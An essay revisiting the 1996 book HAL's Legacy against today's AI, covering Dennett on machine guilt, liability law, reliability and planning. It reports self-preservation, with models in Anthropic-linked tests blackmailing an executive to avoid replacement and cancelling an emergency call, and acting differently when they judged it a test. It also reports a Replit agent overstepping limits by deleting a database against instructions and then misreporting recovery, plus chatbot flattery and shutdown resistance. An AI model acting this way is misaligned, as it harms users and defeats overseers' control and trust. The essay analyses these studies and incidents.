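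Others made riskier forecasts. Garfinkel predicted that true language understanding would arrive in ten to thirty years, between 2007 and 2027, and chatbots that could answer questions on almost any subject arrived well within that range. Larry Smarr, who directed the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, guessed in 1997 that the undergraduates of 2020 would have "a very good shot at being a parent of HAL". He was close, though the main developers of such systems were somewhat older than he guessed.

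### Generalists and specialists

These dates reflected a disagreement about method. Minsky told Dr. Dobb's readers that the field should go back to the deepest questions about general intelligence and "quit wasting time on little projects". Lenat also wanted generality first, but he thought the missing part was knowledge rather than principles. Schank preferred specialized programs. In the late 1970s his group at Yale built CYRUS, an expert on one man, the American Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. It read news reports about him and stored the facts. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the British prime minister's wife, it replied that she had, at a party in Israel. Schank called HAL "an unrealistic conception of an intelligent machine" and was pleased that many researchers had stopped imagining such things.

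Large language models seem to vindicate Minsky and Lenat, because one model can discuss diplomacy, chess and medicine without anyone having built a separate expert for each. Schank also deserves a little credit, since today's assistants hand some jobs, such as exact arithmetic, to specialised programs.

But this generality came partly from speech recognition, one of the practical problems that Minsky thought had distracted the field, and not from the research he wanted. Kurzweil's chapter explains that listeners guess what is coming and then check the guess against the sound. When Bowman says "That's rather a difficult question to ...", HAL can expect "answer" before hearing it. Speech engineers therefore built statistical models of which words tend to follow which. Large language models learn by making the same kind of guess over vastly more text, and they pick up much of what Lenat's staff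 were typing in. None of the contributors seems to have expected this kind of guessing to lead to general conversation. Kurzweil proposed to build a machine like HAL by scanning brains.

Mindplex credits Wolfram with foresight. In his interview with Stork, Wolfram suggested tackling problems such as scene analysis with simple systems like cellular automata, and dismissed "all those cognitive things" as icing on the cake. Mindplex reads this as a description of today's language models, in which a simple network trained on a lot of data produces surprising results. In 2023, Wolfram wrote that ChatGPT shows how large numbers of simple elements can do remarkable and unexpected things.

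Language models resemble cellular automata only loosely. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow one fixed rule, such as turning black when exactly one neighbour is black. Complicated patterns can emerge, but nobody shows the grid examples or corrects its mistakes. A language model gets its abilities from training, which Wolfram doesn't mention in the remarks Mindplex reports. Dennett came closer on this point because he wanted a machine to learn from experience as a child does, although he expected it to need a body.

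## How the worries about HAL-like machines turned out

Dennett had a moral reason as well as a practical one for wanting a machine to grow up in a body. He thought nobody could blame a machine for killing unless it understood a little of what human life is like, and that living among people was the only practical way to learn this. Lenat worried about a machine's values, Iyer about its software, Wilkins about its plans and Picard about its feelings.

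Two of the contributors, Dennett and Minsky, had certainly heard the larger fear. Bryson and Kime recall in *Just Another Artifact* a workshop that Dennett chaired and Minsky attended at Tufts University in March 1995. On the second day, the group discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably decided that humanity was not worth supporting. Little of that discussion appeared in *HAL's Legacy*.

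### Could HAL be guilty?

Dennett starts from the legal idea of *mens rea*, or "guilty mind". A killer is guilty of murder only if they had a culpable state of mind, which in the definition Dennett quotes may be a purpose, a belief or mere negligence. It need not involve emotion, so Mr Spock of *Star Trek* could have one. Deep Blue already had simple purposes and beliefs, in the sense that Kasparov could best understand its moves by assuming it had them. Dennett calls anything people can predict this way an intentional system. He credits Deep Blue, not its programmers, with beating Kasparov in the first game of the 1996 match. But Deep Blue could not deserve blame, because it had no way to do wrong when it could only play chess and could not even consider cheating.

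Dennett argues that blame requires higher-order intentionality, the ability to have beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because its designers built in that habit, and it cannot examine or criticise the way it plays. HAL apparently can examine itself. When it calls the AE-35 fault puzzling and says that it has never seen anything quite like it, it is noticing that something is new, which takes more than reacting to it. It also complains of a suspicion about the mission that it cannot get rid of. As Bowman disconnects it, HAL says that it is enthusiastic about the mission and wants to help him. This may well be a lie, but Dennett counts even that as evidence that HAL has a mind, because only something capable of meaning such a statement could make it insincerely.

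Dennett explains how HAL could be guilty, then considers two defences. The first is that HAL may have been insane, if a fault or the strain of the mission had upset whatever serves as its emotions. He calls this "emotional misalignment", but he means a breakdown, not what researchers now call misalignment. The second is that HAL's trainers may have brainwashed it, so that new evidence and arguments could no longer change its mind. The only sign of brainwashing he finds is HAL's mistake about the AE-35.

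The last defence Dennett considers for HAL is duress. He says he would tell a court that disconnecting HAL was assault rather than attempted murder, because Bowman only moved the memory blocks out of HAL's reach and someone could put them back. HAL might not have known that a computer can wake up again, in which case its trainers were partly to blame for not telling it. Dennett gives no verdict, and ends by asking what a person would do if they thought the mission mattered more than anything else. Self-defence is a weak plea for killing the three hibernating astronauts, who had threatened nobody.

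Dennett's argument is weakest in its evidence that HAL has thoughts about its thoughts, because nearly all of that evidence comes from what HAL says. Relying on it was reasonable in 1996, when no computer could talk like HAL. A chatbot today will say that it is puzzled or doubts its own reasoning, but it may say so only because people often do in the text it learned from. Bryson and Kime's title suggests a more basic objection, that an AI system is an artefact like any other and people are mistaken when they see themselves in it. Dennett could answer that HAL's conduct is also evidence, since HAL keeps secrets and plans ahead. That is a good answer for HAL, whose thoughts Clarke describes in the novel. But a court judging a real machine would need a way to tell whether it has beliefs about its own beliefs or only produces sentences about them, and Dennett does not offer one.

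Dennett later put more emphasis on the responsibility of the people behind the machines. In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, a 2023 *Atlantic* essay, he called for heavy penalties for people who make AI systems that pass for human beings. Stork wrote in his introduction to the 2020 reprint that for quite some time the guilty mind that mattered would belong to "some power-hungry human villain using AI".

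### Whom the law blames

Recent laws also put responsibility on people and companies. The European Union's 2024 directive on liability for defective products covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for deaths and injuries that a defect causes, even if the manufacturer took care. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, addresses situations like HAL's. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

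In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to compensate for any damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

These rules cover only compensation. If a real HAL killed Frank Poole, his parents could sue its manufacturer, but to prove murder, a prosecutor would have to show that some person had a guilty mind. The officials who ordered HAL to deceive the crew would be the obvious suspects, though they presumably never expected anyone to die.

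### Is killing worse than lying?

*CYC*, a student paper on the Cyc project (Stoffer, 2000), reports that Lenat's chapter calls HAL's nastiness the least believable thing about it. He argued that arrogance and a determination to survive at all costs are human traits, which a machine would not have because they are an inefficient way to get anything done. In an interview for *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), he instead attributed the killings to HAL's conflicting orders not to lie to the crew and to lie to them about the mission. He said that "no one ever told HAL that killing is worse than lying," but that his team had told Cyc.

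The explanations are compatible, but the second does not require HAL to care about its own survival. HAL has two orders that it cannot obey together, and killing the crew resolves the conflict because it leaves nobody to lie to. A machine with common sense would know that this is a terrible solution. Lenat made the same point to Hiltzik by asking whether anyone would let a robot around the house that did not understand the relative value of a moth and a baby.

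Large language models have all this knowledge, and some still behave badly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, tested sixteen models from several developers in invented workplaces. In the main test, the model handled email for a company and had a goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. A few other models rarely did.

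Another test was closer to the film. The executive was trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

These rates do not measure how often such things happen in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals and put the compromising information right in front of them. They called the server-room test extremely contrived, and knew of no case of this kind outside experiments. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it concluded the situation was a test. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

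Even so, the results cast some doubt on Lenat's explanation of HAL. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. The researchers also added explicit rules, including one against jeopardising human safety, which is close to what Lenat said HAL lacked. Blackmail became much less common but did not stop. A system's knowledge can evidently include the fact that killing is worse than lying without that fact determining what the system does.

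Lenat was right about the danger of conflicting aims. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement. But some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat. Nobody had designed them to protect themselves, so Lenat was too confident that a machine would lack that human trait. They may have learned it from human writing, which includes many stories about computers like HAL.

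### Vouching for software

Wurth identifies Iyer, who wrote the chapter on reliability, as a professor at the University of Illinois. Dr. Dobb's calls him a performance analyst at Intel, apparently confusing him with someone else. The standard method for making hardware reliable shows why Iyer trusted software less. Suppose that a computer has three identical processors and accepts whatever answer at least two of them give. If each fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

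3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

When three processors vote on an answer and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. But if the fault is in the program they all run, all three give the same wrong answer, so the chance of failure stays at one in a thousand. Different teams can write separate versions of the program, but they tend to make some of the same mistakes.

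In the film, mission control runs this sort of check with a twin of HAL on Earth, which finds that HAL is wrong about the AE-35. Since the twin is supposed to be identical, something in HAL's situation must have caused the difference, and the secret orders are a likely cause.

Iyer's doubts about software have held up well. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud computing business disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day, although the hardware was working. Amazon ran several copies of one program in parallel for safety, but they got out of sync and together erased the internet address of an important database.

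Dennett thought that HAL's claim to be "incapable of error" was the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name refers to heuristics, which save time by ignoring some possibilities and so must sometimes miss the right one. He quotes Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent". Errors are even harder to rule out in a neural network, because engineers cannot read it as they would a program. They mostly have to test how it behaves, and the Claude Opus 4 results suggest that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

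Anthropic, a leading AI developer, claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim that October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thought that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that the methods behind the report would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Still, Anthropic claimed much less for its models than HAL's makers did for HAL, and it let outsiders check its claim.

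### Plans and surprises

HAL makes several plans in the film, including one to test the AE-35 and one to kill the crew. *HAL Origins* lists what Wilkins says such planning takes: breaking a goal into smaller ones, anticipating obstacles, and going back when a step fails. This was difficult for the programs of his day, even when they only had to stack toy blocks. HAL's plan to kill Bowman illustrates Wilkins's point that nobody can prepare for everything. HAL doesn't expect Bowman to get back inside without his helmet, but he does.

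Today's AI agents partly avoid the problem because they do not need a complete plan. They take a step, look at the result and choose the next one, so they can handle many situations that no programmer prepared for. But nobody knows beforehand what steps they will take. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was testing Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. When he asked why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had panicked on finding what looked like empty data. An agent's account of its own motives is not very reliable, but an unexpected result is the kind of obstacle Wilkins had in mind.

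Replit responded by keeping the agent's test data separate from its customers' live data. HAL's makers, by contrast, gave it control of the airlocks and the life support. Replit's change follows from Wilkins's argument, since it makes sense to limit the damage an agent can do if its developer cannot foresee every situation.

### Machines that read feelings

Picard and Lenat disagreed about emotions. Lenat thought a machine would be more efficient without them. Picard suggested, in a remark Pham quotes, that their absence "may be a key reason" nobody had built a machine like HAL. In First Monday's *FM Interviews*, she explains that people whose brain damage disconnects their emotions from their thinking have trouble making sensible everyday decisions. So far the evidence favours Lenat, since large language models can discuss most subjects even though nobody designed emotions into them. But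 training may have given them something that serves the same function.

Picard also saw the risks. In her chapter, as quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines* (1998), she asked whether people can build computers that recognise feelings, have empathy and "never bring about harm through their emotional reactions". People disagree about how emotional HAL itself is. Picard considered it the most emotional character in the film, and Stork told Wurth that its silky voice had "just the right amount of emotion", but The American's *HAL revisited* describes the voice as flat and eerie.

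Picard asked whether people were ready for such machines, but she was more worried about computers that ignored feelings. She told First Monday that people might suffer if they spent all their waking hours with a device that took no account of their emotions. Chatbots have created nearly the opposite problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it made the chatbot too flattering. That October the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

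One of her proposals was educational software that would recognise when a student was frustrated and change its approach. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or other bodily signs in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Tutoring software that watched a pupil's face for frustration would probably be illegal there, but the ban does not cover software that infers frustration from what a pupil types.

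### What people now take from HAL

Some people think that AI has already begun to behave like HAL. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported on experiments in which some models had resisted being shut down, and it opened the report with HAL's plot against the astronauts. The comparison draws only on the film. It is partly fair, but HAL also ran the ship and lived through the consequences, while the models were taking part in tests.

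Others reply that no present system could do what HAL does. METR's review partly supports this view, since it found that the models' limited abilities were the main reason to think the risk was low. The book could support it too, because it lists things HAL can do that real machines could not, but that list has become much shorter since 1996. Anyone who argues that AI is safe because it is not very capable also has to make the argument again for every new model.

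A third view is that HAL was confused rather than malicious. It goes back to Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which Dr. Chandra explains that HAL malfunctioned because it was ordered to lie. Lenat made much the same case to Hiltzik, as did Dennett when he suggested that the trainers should have told HAL more. This view is the most useful of the three for anyone building such systems, because it focuses on the instructions people give them. But confusion does not fully explain the behavior of the models in Anthropic's tests, several of which had written that blackmail was wrong.
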